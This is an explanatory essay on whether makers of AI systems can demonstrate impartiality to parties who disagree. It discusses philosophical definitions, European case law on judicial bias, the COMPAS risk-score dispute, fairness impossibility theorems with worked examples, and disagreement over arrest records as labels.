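# Can an AI system demonstrate its own impartiality to parties who disagree?

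## What impartiality means and what would count as showing it

A decision is impartial if it is not influenced by who will gain or lose from it. People expect impartiality of judges, umpires and examiners, and they now expect it of AI systems too, now that these systems score defendants for courts, answer political questions and help to decide disputes. People who dislike a system's output often accuse it of favouring the other side, and its makers often respond with disclosure, which means publishing its rules, data, instructions, reasons or test results. Whether disclosure can settle the accusation depends on what impartiality is and what it would take to show it to someone who doubts it.

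Chatbots are currently being accused of political bias. *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for public comment on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that provide answers. To see how such an accusation can arise, suppose a user asks a chatbot whether voters should have to show identification at the polls. The chatbot gives the arguments for and against at equal length, then adds that recorded cases of voters impersonating someone else are rare. A supporter of identification laws thinks the added sentence favors the other side, because undetected fraud is never recorded. An opponent objects to the equal length because she thinks the rarity of fraud nearly settles the question, yet the answer mentions it only at the end. The company then publishes its instructions to the chatbot,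 which include an order to treat both sides fairly. Both readers approve of the order but still object to the answer.

### Gert's definition

Neither reader has said in what respect the chatbot should be impartial, or between whom. The philosopher Bernard Gert (2005), in the encyclopedia article *Impartiality*, thought the word has no clear meaning without those two details. He defined an agent as impartial in respect R towards group G exactly when the agent's actions in that respect don't depend on which members of G gain or lose by them. A teacher may grade exams impartially among her students and still favour the boys when she calls on people in class.

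Gert's definition rules out one influence on a decision but leaves open what should influence it. It also suggests a way to look for partiality, which is to swap the winners and the losers and see whether the decision changes. A paired test does roughly this with an AI system by giving it two inputs that differ only in the side or group concerned and comparing the outputs. Making the inputs differ only in that respect is hard, because two political questions are seldom exact mirror images.

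Gert argued that someone can be impartial without treating like cases alike, which is how many people would define impartiality. His example is a disgruntled baseball umpire who changes his strike zone every three innings, from the widest that the rules allow to the narrowest and back again, without caring which team it helps. He calls the same pitch differently in the first inning and the fifth. He is a bad umpire, and people will suspect him of favouritism, but he is impartial between the two teams. Similarly, giving different answers to the same question on different days does not by itself mean that a chatbot has taken a side. It is also possible for a chatbot to be perfectly consistent and take the same side every time.

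Gert also imagined two consistent umpires, one who likes high-scoring games and one who likes low-scoring games. Both are impartial between the teams, but neither is impartial between pitchers and batters. Similarly, a chatbot could treat a country's two largest parties alike and slight all the small ones. A report that tested only the two largest would be accurate but wouldn't address the small parties' complaint. Gert argued that there is no impartial way to pick the group towards which morality requires impartiality, because the concept doesn't apply until a group is specified. He had disputes over animals and fetuses in mind, but the point also applies to a company choosing which political divisions to measure.

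*Neutrality*, which is easily confused with impartiality, means taking no side on a disputed question. A judge who finds for the plaintiff is no longer neutral on the claim but may have been impartial throughout. Impartial judges can also reach opposite verdicts. Gert noted that if they could not, every split decision by informed and competent US Supreme Court justices would prove that at least one of them was partial. Reaching a conclusion on voter identification therefore does not show that a chatbot is partial, even if a rival chatbot reaches the opposite conclusion.

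*Accuracy* also differs from impartiality. The grumbling umpire gets pitches wrong without favouring anyone, while a speaker can favour one side using only true statements. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) argues that it isn't enough to ask AI systems to be truthful, because there are plenty of ways to deceive with true facts alone. He also sets aside *objectivity*, which people sometimes use to mean balance or fairness, as too incoherent to build on.

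Impartiality does not guarantee equal outcomes either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) describes a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. Being impartial among the candidates means choosing on merit, so one gets the job and the others get nothing, while being impartial among her children means caring for them equally, regardless of merit. In another of the entry's examples, a parent tosses a coin to decide which of two sons inherits an heirloom, having already promised it to one of them. The toss is impartial, but most people would still call it wrong because it ignores the promise.

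That last case explains why critics rarely stop at Gert's formal notion. When they call a system biased, they mean that something influenced it that should not have. The Encyclopedia entry describes "bias" as a loaded term because it implies that the consideration should have been excluded. John Stuart Mill's account of impartiality as a duty of justice relies on the same judgement, since it requires being influenced only by the considerations that ought to influence the case. Two parties can both accept Mill's definition and still disagree about which considerations those are.

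The philosopher Brad Hooker distinguished between applying a rule impartially and justifying the rule itself from an impartial standpoint. An agent applies a rule impartially when it is guided by the distinctions the rule makes and not by any favouritism that conflicts with them. A company that publishes its rule, along with records showing that its AI system follows the rule for everyone, has addressed whether the rule is applied impartially, but it has not yet answered a critic who thinks the rule itself favours one side.

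### Actual and apparent bias

Human judges are also accused of bias, and European law has a settled way of handling the accusation. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to an independent and impartial tribunal. The European Court of Human Rights describes two tests of impartiality in its *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2024). The subjective test concerns actual bias, meaning a particular judge's personal conviction and behaviour. The Court presumes the judge is impartial until someone proves otherwise, for instance by showing that the judge displayed hostility. Courtesy or sympathy towards a victim is not enough. The objective test concerns apparent bias. Here the Court considers whether ascertainable facts, apart from the judge's conduct, raise a legitimate doubt about impartiality, and whether the tribunal offered sufficient guarantees to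 exclude that doubt. The complaining party's fear of bias is important but not decisive, because it must be objectively justified.

Evidence of what a judge privately thinks is hard to obtain, and in the vast majority of cases the European Court has relied on the objective test. Teuwens (2026) analyses *Kaya v. Belgium*, a case which shows that this test can be enough on its own to establish a violation. In 2010 a judge presided over the criminal court that convicted a Mr Kaya of social security fraud and other offences. In 2017 the same judge sat on the Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest court, when it rejected most of Kaya's final appeal. Kaya did not allege personal bias, but in January 2026 the European Court still unanimously found a violation. It held that the judge's two roles were enough to justify doubt about his impartiality, and that the seven years between them did not remove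 that doubt. It also noted that the Court of Cassation had no internal check that could have kept the judge off the case or warned the parties.

By contrast, a complaint by Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, failed in October 2026. He had argued in 2013 that the judges who upheld his conviction for tax fraud were not impartial, and his family pursued the case after his death. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Berlusconi* records that the Court accepted this part of the complaint for examination but found no violation, and declared the rest inadmissible. According to Il Post's *La Corte europea dei diritti dell'uomo ha respinto un ricorso di Berlusconi* (2026), the reason was that his lawyers had not shown partiality. That is weaker than showing that the judges were impartial, which the law did not require because the burden of proof was on the person complaining.

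No comparable rule obliges the critics of an AI system to presume anything in its favour. Some advocates of automated justice come close to proposing one. In *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, Peluso Lopes (2025) describes their argument that an objective machine would do better than human judges, who are biased and whose minds are inscrutable. She rejects it, partly because training data carry the prejudices of past practice and partly because an opaque system can repeat an error at great scale. She also warns that the developer of a tool for analysing precedents might leave out a line of cases that went against the developer's interests. Gert's definition would count this as partiality, but a litigant would struggle to detect it, and a judge who relied on the tool would have no means of noticing.

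*Judicial Impartiality and Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Article 6* (Stolper, 2026) concludes that bias inside an AI system is even harder for the parties to prove than bias in a judge, so the analysis may have to rest on the objective test. In practice, this means examining facts that outsiders can establish, such as whether the court told the parties about the system, what part it played and who supervised it. These safeguards can remove reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they cannot establish that the output was free of influence. The legal model also depends on a court with authority to say which fears are justified, and a dispute over a chatbot usually lacks one.

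### What "demonstrate" can mean

A maker who says that it has demonstrated its system's impartiality may be claiming any of three things.

Showing impartiality may mean giving *good evidence* of it, enough to raise a reasonable observer's confidence. Such evidence varies in strength and can usually be interpreted in more than one way. Stolper recounts a French project that applied machine learning to asylum decisions and found that certain judges had rejected most of the applications before them. Some people took the pattern as a sign of bias, and France responded by making it a crime to analyse the behaviour of individual judges. A high rejection rate is some evidence of bias, but an observer who doesn't know whether those judges received weaker cases cannot tell whether bias or the mix of cases explains it.

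A stronger claim is that the maker has given *a proof that a distrustful party can check* without relying on the maker's word. When two people toss a coin in the open, each can watch it land. Some software can be inspected in a similar way. According to Stolper, an examiner can verify the algorithm, source code and data of a logic-based system, but a machine-learning system has so many parameters that its path to a decision is hard to trace, so examiners turn to the training data and to tests of the output. Even a perfect check proves only the statement being checked. Both sons can confirm that the coin was fair, but the one who had the promise will still object to deciding by coin toss.

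Or the maker may mean that it has persuaded the other party. That depends on how people react, which psychologists have studied. Peluso Lopes reviews experiments by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker in which participants judged outcomes fairer when they came from an adversarial procedure than from one led by the judge, mainly because the disputants had more control over the evidence and arguments. Later field studies of real hearings supported the finding, and people who thought a procedure fair were more willing to accept and obey a decision that went against them. The research also found that litigants value a chance to speak even when it is unlikely to change the result. So the other party may be persuaded without any proof of impartiality, and may also remain unconvinced by a sound proof.

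### The statistical vocabulary

We need a few more terms to discuss disputes about systems that score people. Suppose a court uses a system to predict which defendants will miss their hearing. The system gives each defendant a *score* from 1 to 10 and flags everyone who scores at or above a *threshold*, which the court sets at 7. Afterwards someone compares the flags with the court's records for 100 defendants.

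| | Missed the hearing | Attended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of the whole group for whom the prediction would be true, here 40 in 100. The 20 people the system flagged who attended are *false positives*, and the 10 it did not flag who missed the hearing are *false negatives*. The false positive rate is 20 of the 60 who attended, or 33 per cent. The false negative rate is 10 of the 40 who missed it, or 25 per cent. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people for whom the prediction came true, here 30 of 50, or 60 per cent.

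A prosecutor can say that most of the people flagged in this table missed their hearing. A defence lawyer can say that the system flagged a third of the people who turned up. Both are right, because they divide by different totals. The dispute over COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, grew out of two readings like these.

To compare groups, an analyst draws up a table for each and picks a *criterion*, a stated test that the system passes or fails. One criterion is *error-rate balance*, which holds when every group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Another is *calibration within groups*, which means that if 60 per cent of the people who score 7 in one group miss their hearing, so do 60 per cent of those who score 7 in every other group. All these figures depend on the *label*, which is the recorded outcome. If a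 clerk marks as absent a defendant who was in hospital or waiting outside the wrong courtroom, the error affects the base rate and everything that follows from it.

### The argument against disclosure

The case for thinking that makers cannot publish their way out of an accusation of bias has five premises.

1. Disclosure shows impartiality only against a criterion.
2. The plausible criteria conflict, so a system that passes one may have to fail another.
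3. The parties disagree about base rates.
4. The parties disagree about which facts are relevant.
5. What the makers disclose may not describe what the system does.

Therefore disclosure alone cannot settle the accusation.

The need for a criterion follows almost directly from Gert. If impartiality is always in some respect and towards some group, then a published document is evidence about it only once somebody has specified the respect, the group, and a test for the absence of influence. The next three premises give separate reasons why opposed parties will not accept the same test or the same result. Whether criteria conflict is partly a mathematical question, while disagreement over base rates and relevance depends on who the parties are. If both sides trust the court's attendance records, they agree on the base rate, and that premise does not apply to them. The readers of the chatbot's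 answer disagree about both the base rate and its relevance, since one doubts the count of frauds and the other thinks the count should have decided the matter.

A separate obstacle is that the system may not follow its published rules. Even if the parties agreed on everything else, publishing the rules would do little to reassure a critic who suspects that the system follows different ones.

How strong the argument is depends on what "demonstrate" means. The argument is stronger against the claim that disclosure will persuade a distrustful opponent than against the claim that it supplies good evidence, because a document can make a reasonable observer more confident without ending the dispute. The conclusion is also limited to disclosure alone, which leaves open whether disclosure could succeed together with an agreed criterion or an audit by someone other than the maker.

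## Why a system cannot pass every statistical test of fairness

The most mathematical premise in the argument against disclosure is that plausible criteria of fairness conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once. Interest revived in 2016, when journalists and a software company disagreed over the fairness of COMPAS.

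### The COMPAS dispute

The American company Northpointe developed COMPAS, which turns a defendant's questionnaire answers into risk scores from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how a news organisation obtained two years of the county's scores and matched them to criminal records. The journalists counted defendants as reoffenders if the police arrested them for a new offence within two years. They treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, partly because Northpointe's own guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores. Their tables give these results for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants:

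| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (arrested again) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that the positive predictive values were about equal, so a judge who saw a higher-risk score had equally good reason to act on it whatever the defendant's race. Other critics of ProPublica relied on calibration within groups, which compares the groups' rearrest rates at each of the ten scores.

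Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reran the comparison on the same data and found that both sides' factual claims were correct. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and its positive predictive values were similar for the two groups at the disputed cutoffs. Its error rates differed between the groups at every cutoff, including the higher one some critics thought ProPublica should have used.

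*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset mistakenly included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall base rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting this changes the predictive values on which Northpointe relied but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

When courts act on the scores, the difference in false positive rates affects defendants' penalties. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives a longer penalty to everyone with a high-risk score and a shorter one to everyone else. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties then equals the difference between the two penalties times the difference between the false positive rates. If a high-risk score added twelve months, then at the rates ProPublica found, penalties for people who will not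 reoffend would average about two and a half months longer for black defendants than for white defendants.

### The false-positive identity

Chouldechova traced the unequal error rates to the unequal base rates, using an equation that follows from the definitions alone. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The outcome is true for pN of them, and the system correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of those, where FNR is the false negative rate. The positive predictive value, PPV, then fixes the number of wrong flags, because there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate, FPR:

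FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates depend only on p/(1 − p), the odds of the outcome, where p is the group's base rate. So if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the system's flags are all correct or all wrong.

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 members each, with base rates of 50 per cent in A and 20 per cent in B. Suppose also that a system has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 80 per cent and a false negative rate (FNR) of 40 per cent in both groups.

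| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome true, flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Outcome true, not flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Outcome false, flagged | 75 | 30 |
| Outcome false, not flagged | 425 | 770 |
| False positive rate | 75/500 = 15% | 30/800 = 3.75% |

The equation gives the same answers: 1 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.0375 for group B. People without the outcome are four times as likely to be flagged if they are in group A.

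The developer could try to equalise the false positive rates, but that would give somebody a new complaint. If the developer lowered group A's rate to 3.75 per cent while keeping the PPV at 80 per cent, the system would miss 85 per cent of the people in group A with the outcome, against 40 per cent in group B. If the developer instead raised group B's rate to 15 per cent while keeping the FNR at 40 per cent, the system would flag 120 people in group B wrongly and 120 correctly, so a flag would be right half the time in group B and 80 per cent of the time in group A.

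The same equation splits the COMPAS gap into three factors. The false positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. Unequal base rates alone would have made it 1.63 times as high. The lower false negative rate for black defendants multiplies that by 1.38, and their slightly higher PPV multiplies it by 0.85. Some difference in error rates was therefore unavoidable once the predictive values were close, but its size also depended on how the scores were spread within each group and where the cutoff fell.

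### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's equation applies to flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: among people with a score of 0.7, for example, 70 per cent have the outcome in each group.
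- *Balance for the positive class*: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend error-rate balance from flags to scores. The theorem is that a score can satisfy all three conditions only if the available data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

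Averages are enough to see why. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Balance means that people with the outcome have some average score s₁, the same in both groups, and people without it have some average score s₀. With base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, this requires:

0.5 s₁ + 0.5 s₀ = 0.5

0.2 s₁ + 0.8 s₀ = 0.2

The only solution is s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, so the system must give a score of 1 to everyone with the outcome and 0 to everyone else. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and would have other solutions. The simplest is to give everyone the shared base rate as a score, which satisfies all three conditions, but a court could not use these scores to distinguish between individuals.

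The theorem applies to any method of computing the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues even assumed that the system knows the true probability of the outcome for each combination of features. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported such findings as showing that the bias "arises inevitably from the test's design". That overstates the design's role, because a judge who estimated the same risks without software would face the same conflict.

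Another common criterion is *statistical parity*, which requires a system to flag the same share of each group. It needs no label, and many legal and professional frameworks use it. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that it conflicts with error-rate balance unless the base rates are equal or the system decides at random. In their hypothetical example, a bank preselects mortgage applicants from two groups, one in which 10 per cent repay on time and one in which 33 per cent do. The bank satisfies both criteria by picking 30 per cent of the good payers and 30 per cent of the bad payers in each group, which is no better than choosing applicants at random.

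Matsui Smola and Smola proved that when base rates differ between groups, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of calibration, statistical parity at every threshold, and error-rate balance at every threshold.

### How much unfairness there is to distribute

These theorems establish that some criterion must fail, but a critic will also want to know by how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answered this for systems that are calibrated over the whole population, though not necessarily within each group. When the outcome is either true or false, they proved that:

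miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (group A's share of people with the outcome − group A's share of people without it)

*Miscalibration* compares how often the outcome occurs in each group among people with the same score. *Imbalance* compares the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Each difference gets more weight where there are many people and both groups are well represented. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is counted as 1 or 0. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

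The identity needs scores, so the flags in the two-group example have to become scores first. The outcome is true for 420 of the 525 flagged people and for 280 of the 1,475 others, which gives scores of 0.80 and 0.19. The mean squared error is then 0.155. Group A makes up 71.4 per cent of people with the outcome and 38.5 per cent of people without it, a difference of 0.330. The budget is 0.155 × 0.330, or about 0.051, and it divides as follows:

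| Comparison between groups A and B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome frequency among flagged people | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 | 0.054 | 0 |
| Outcome frequency among unflagged people | 0.320 − 0.094 = 0.226 | 0.180 | 0.041 |
| Average score among people with the outcome | 0 | 0.071 | 0 |
| Average score among people without the outcome | 0.069 | 0.154 | 0.011 |

The contributions add up to 0.051 before rounding. Most of that total comes from miscalibration among unflagged people, which a report giving only positive predictive values would not show. Among people who score 0.19, the true risk is 32 per cent in group A and 9 per cent in group B, so the score understates the risk in group A and overstates it in group B. Members of group B can therefore complain that the score overstates their risk, while members of group A can complain that people without the outcome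 score higher in their group than in group B.

Since the budget is proportional to the mean squared error, a more accurate system has less unfairness to distribute. Elzayn and Goldin found that total unfairness shrank on COMPAS and three other datasets as they gave their models more features. Standard methods for making a system fairer mostly replaced one kind of unfairness with another, and tended to increase the total when they reduced accuracy.

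But greater accuracy would not satisfy every critic. If the PPV in the two-group example rose to 90 per cent and the FNR fell to 10 per cent, the budget would fall from 0.051 to 0.021. The false positive rates would fall to 10 per cent for group A and 2.5 per cent for group B. The gap would narrow, but group A's rate would still be four times group B's. Violations in opposite directions also cancel in the budget, so a small budget doesn't guarantee that each violation is small.

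The parties might accept a system that passes several tests approximately. Elzayn and Goldin cite a 2023 study by Bell and colleagues, which found that tolerating small violations can make this feasible in practice, especially for more accurate models. But Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. ProPublica found that COMPAS's forecasts of reoffending were right 61 per cent of the time, which is far from perfect. The parties would also have to agree on how large a violation to tolerate.

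Two other results soften the conflict. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a weaker condition, related to calibration, that is compatible with error-rate balance outside trivial cases. Elzayn and Goldin showed that the impossibility can disappear when the outcome is a quantity, such as an amount of money, rather than a yes or no. Neither result removes the conflict for someone who insists on full calibration for a yes-or-no prediction.

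### Adding more tests

Matsui Smola and Smola proved that if the two groups' data differ, a system that passes every fairness criterion on a finite list can still fail one that is not on it. Its maker therefore cannot answer every critic by testing more criteria.

A statistical test of fairness can compare the average of some function of people's data between two groups. Imagine that everyone in one group has two past arrests, while half of the other group have none and half have four. Both groups average two arrests, so they pass a test that compares average arrests. They fail a test that compares the share of people with more than three arrests, which is zero in the first group and half in the second.

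Matsui Smola and Smola make the general argument geometrically. They represent each group's data as a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions, built so that different distributions always occupy different points. An arrow from one point to the other, which they call δ, captures every difference between the groups. Each criterion is a direction in this space, and its result is the length of the arrow's shadow along that direction. A system passes when the arrow is perpendicular to that direction. In an ordinary room, an arrow pointing straight up has no shadow along the north–south or east–west lines on the floor, so the system would pass both of those tests however long the arrow was.

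If the groups differ, δ is not zero, and if every criterion on the checklist passes, δ is perpendicular to all of them. The direction of δ can then serve as a new criterion, which is not already on the list because it is perpendicular to everything there. The new criterion fails because the arrow's shadow along its own direction is its full length, which is not zero. If the data changed so that this criterion passed too, the same argument would produce another failure as long as the groups still differed. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one holds even when the base rates are equal. A similar argument covers error rates, by comparing only people with the same outcome, and calibration, by looking at data and outcomes together.

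Testing more criteria still reduces the largest difference that can remain between the groups. The best choice of m criteria tests the m directions in which the combined data vary most. The largest remaining difference is then R × λʳ, where λ is the variance in the next untested direction, and R and r limit how much of the groups' difference can lie in directions with little variance. If the variances fall in proportion to j^(−α), where j is a direction's rank, the largest remaining difference shrinks in proportion to m^(−αr). With α = 2 and r = 1/2, doubling the number of criteria halves it. On the COMPAS data, two well-chosen criteria left 10 per cent of the squared difference between the groups. The same reduction took 12 criteria on a US income dataset and 30 on a Californian one. These criteria were abstract mathematical directions, however, not the error rates or predictive values that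 a court would recognise.

Matsui Smola and Smola proved that when base rates differ, engineers cannot fully solve the problem by removing group information from the features before training a model. For every model built on the features to be fair, the features must look the same in both groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome. But half of group A has the outcome and only a fifth of group B does. Even if people with the outcome look the same in both groups, and so do people without it, the groups will differ overall unless people with the outcome look exactly like people without it, in which case the features predict nothing.

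A system can narrow the gap between the rates at which it flags two groups, but beyond a certain point its error rates must differ between them. The gap in flagging rates plus the larger of the gaps in error rates must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. For example, if 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B have the outcome, a system could flag 60 per cent of people with the outcome and 15 per cent of people without it in both groups. The sum must therefore be at least 0.30 × 0.45, or 13.5 percentage points. The system exactly meets this minimum, because its error rates are equal and it flags 37.5 per cent of group A and 24 per cent of group B.

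If we read the checklist theorem as a claim about impartiality, it sets too strict a standard, because it counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, even one that has no bearing on the decision. If two groups of defendants differed in height, a system would fail a test that compared heights, but no defendant would have a complaint unless height affected the score. Gert defines partiality as an influence on a decision, and a difference in the data does not by itself influence a decision. Matsui Smola and Smola concede in an appendix that whether a difference matters depends on the application.

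They also concede that a finite set of tests can establish some narrower claims. If the data can take only d values, d − 1 suitable tests are enough to establish that the groups have the same distribution. A COMPAS score has ten possible values, so nine comparisons would establish whether the scores have the same distribution in both groups, and eighteen would do so separately for people who reoffended and people who did not. The theorem is better evidence that makers cannot end the argument by adding tests. A determined opponent can always find another that the system fails, but still has to explain why that test matters.

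### Whether fairness requires these criteria

The conflict between criteria would matter much less if fairness did not require most of them. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises an argument by the philosopher Brian Hedden that it does not. Hedden imagined two rooms of people, where each person holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A system reads each mark and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. It ignores which room people are in and uses the best possible information about each coin, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to either room.

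Suppose each room holds 100 people. In room 1, half the coins have a 90 per cent chance of heads and half have a 10 per cent chance. In room 2, the chances are 60 and 40 per cent. About 50 people in each room will toss heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive and false negative rates are both 10 per cent in room 1 and 40 per cent in room 2, and the positive predictive values are 90 and 60 per cent. Calibration within groups holds. Statistical parity also holds, because the system predicts heads for 50 people in each room, but it would fail if one room had more coins that favour heads. Hedden concluded that a perfectly fair system can violate most of the statistical criteria, so those criteria cannot be necessary for fairness. If calibration within groups is the only one left, fairness does not require a system to meet conflicting criteria.

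In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) made a narrower case against requiring equal false positive rates. He objected that people who describe a trade-off between this criterion and calibration assume that both measure something important. There is good reason to doubt that false positive rates do, because they depend on who else is in the group. Suppose the police arrested another 500 people from group A, all so low-risk that the system flagged none of them, and none went on to have the outcome. Group A's false positive rate would fall from 15 to 7.5 per cent, although nothing would have changed for the 75 people wrongly flagged.

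Hertweck and her co-authors reply that the mark on a coin describes that coin, whereas a defendant's risk score comes from data about other people who resemble the defendant. They argue that these kinds of prediction differ morally and may need different fairness constraints. The reply has some force because a developer chooses which features to collect, whereas nobody chose how predictable the coins in room 2 would be. If the chosen features work poorly for one group, its members suffer more errors.

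Calibration is also too weak to be the only test. A system could give everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.2. If those were the groups' actual rates, the system would be perfectly calibrated within groups, even though each person's score depended only on group membership. Hedden's argument therefore better supports the claim that a failed test does not prove unfairness than the claim that any calibrated system can be trusted. It would resolve a dispute between two parties only if both accepted that a risk score is relevantly like the mark on a coin.

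### What a passed test shows to someone who prefers another

Suppose Northpointe shows a defence lawyer that COMPAS flags are right equally often for black and white defendants. If she accepts the recorded base rates, which differ between the two groups, she can use Chouldechova's equation to work out that the error rates must differ too. If she judges fairness by error rates, Northpointe's accurate evidence confirms that the system is unfair by her standard. Likewise, a company that disclosed equal error rates would give evidence of unfairness to a prosecutor who judged fairness by predictive values.

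The lawyer would be wrong to treat the difference in error rates as proof of partiality, because even a system that nobody had designed to favour either group would show such a difference. Better evidence would be an equally accurate system with a smaller difference, together with the maker's reasons for not using it. The dispute would then be about a choice the maker made and could be asked to justify.

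Even someone who accepts a fairness criterion has reason to examine a model that meets it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that a model can satisfy statistical parity while favouring a group on one feature and penalising it on another, because the two biases cancel out. It also warns that results for small groups are noisy, which can produce false alarms. Some complaints may not depend on comparing groups at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes these non-comparative complaints from comparative ones. For example, a defendant whose score is based on someone else's criminal record has a complaint regardless of how the system treats other groups.

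The premise that plausible criteria conflict therefore holds only when base rates differ, prediction is imperfect, and the parties insist that their preferred criteria be met exactly. COMPAS met the first two conditions, and the two sides' choice of tests met the third. The theorems concern predictions about people in groups, so they do not establish that tests of a chatbot's political balance must conflict. They also take the base rates as given, although the parties may disagree about whether an arrest record shows who reoffended.

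## When the parties disagree about base rates

Two people may disagree about how many defendants reoffend for any of three reasons. They may trust the same records but estimate the rate differently, perhaps because each has seen only some of them. They may disagree about the label, such as whether an arrest shows that someone committed an offence. Or they may disagree about the sample, meaning whether the people in the records resemble those the system will score.

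### Arrests and offences

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute used arrests to measure reoffending. Chouldechova acknowledged that the outcome of interest is reoffending itself, which her data could not show because the police fail to identify many offenders. If the police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, a fairness test based on arrests can mislead.

Developers also have to choose which arrests to count. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), arrests for any offence provide more data, but arrests for violent offences are more meaningful. The choice matters because arrest data may err in different directions for different crimes. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova's *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs,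 although the police are more than twice as likely to arrest black Americans for drug offences. A critic of COMPAS can use this to argue that arrest records exaggerate the difference between the groups' base rates.

Records of violent crime point the other way. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang et al., 2021) analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police made an arrest in 56 per cent of incidents with a white offender and 42 per cent of those with a black offender. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62 against 44 per cent) and robbery (36 against 19 per cent), and small for murder and rape.

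Much of the gap came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 per cent in and around Nashville. Police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates within each area, but Memphis accounted for 51 per cent of Tennessee's simple assaults by black offenders and 5 per cent of those by white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into solving crimes against black victims, and that communities which distrust the police may cooperate less with them.

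On these figures, arrests would understate violent offending by black people more than by white people. But the data exclude unreported crimes, and when the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, even the direction of the racial gap depended on which incidents they included. Two parties can therefore both cite sound research on arrests and still disagree about which group's base rate is too high.

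### How a disputed label changes the result

In the earlier two-group example, the system had a positive predictive value of 80 per cent in both groups. Suppose a critic believes that a fifth of the recorded outcomes in group A are false, because the police arrested people who had done nothing. She thinks these errors fall evenly on flagged and unflagged people, and she accepts the records for group B.

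| | Group A, as recorded | Group A, according to the critic | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome true, flagged | 300 | 240 | 120 |
| Outcome true, not flagged | 200 | 160 | 80 |
| Outcome false, flagged | 75 | 135 | 30 |
| Outcome false, not flagged | 425 | 465 | 770 |
| Base rate | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 22.5% | 3.75% |

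The maker published the records to show that a flag means the same thing in both groups. The critic concludes from the same records that a flag is right 80 per cent of the time in group B and only 64 per cent in group A. She also thinks the base rates are closer together than the maker does, yet on her figures group A's false positive rate is six times group B's, compared with four times on the maker's.

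Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova found a similar effect in the COMPAS data. They supposed that the records were right for black defendants but missed some reoffending by white defendants. If 12 per cent of the white defendants had reoffended without being caught, the two groups would have had equal base rates. For most ways of dividing these hidden reoffenders between flagged and unflagged defendants, the gaps in error rates grew, even though unequal base rates help to explain those gaps.

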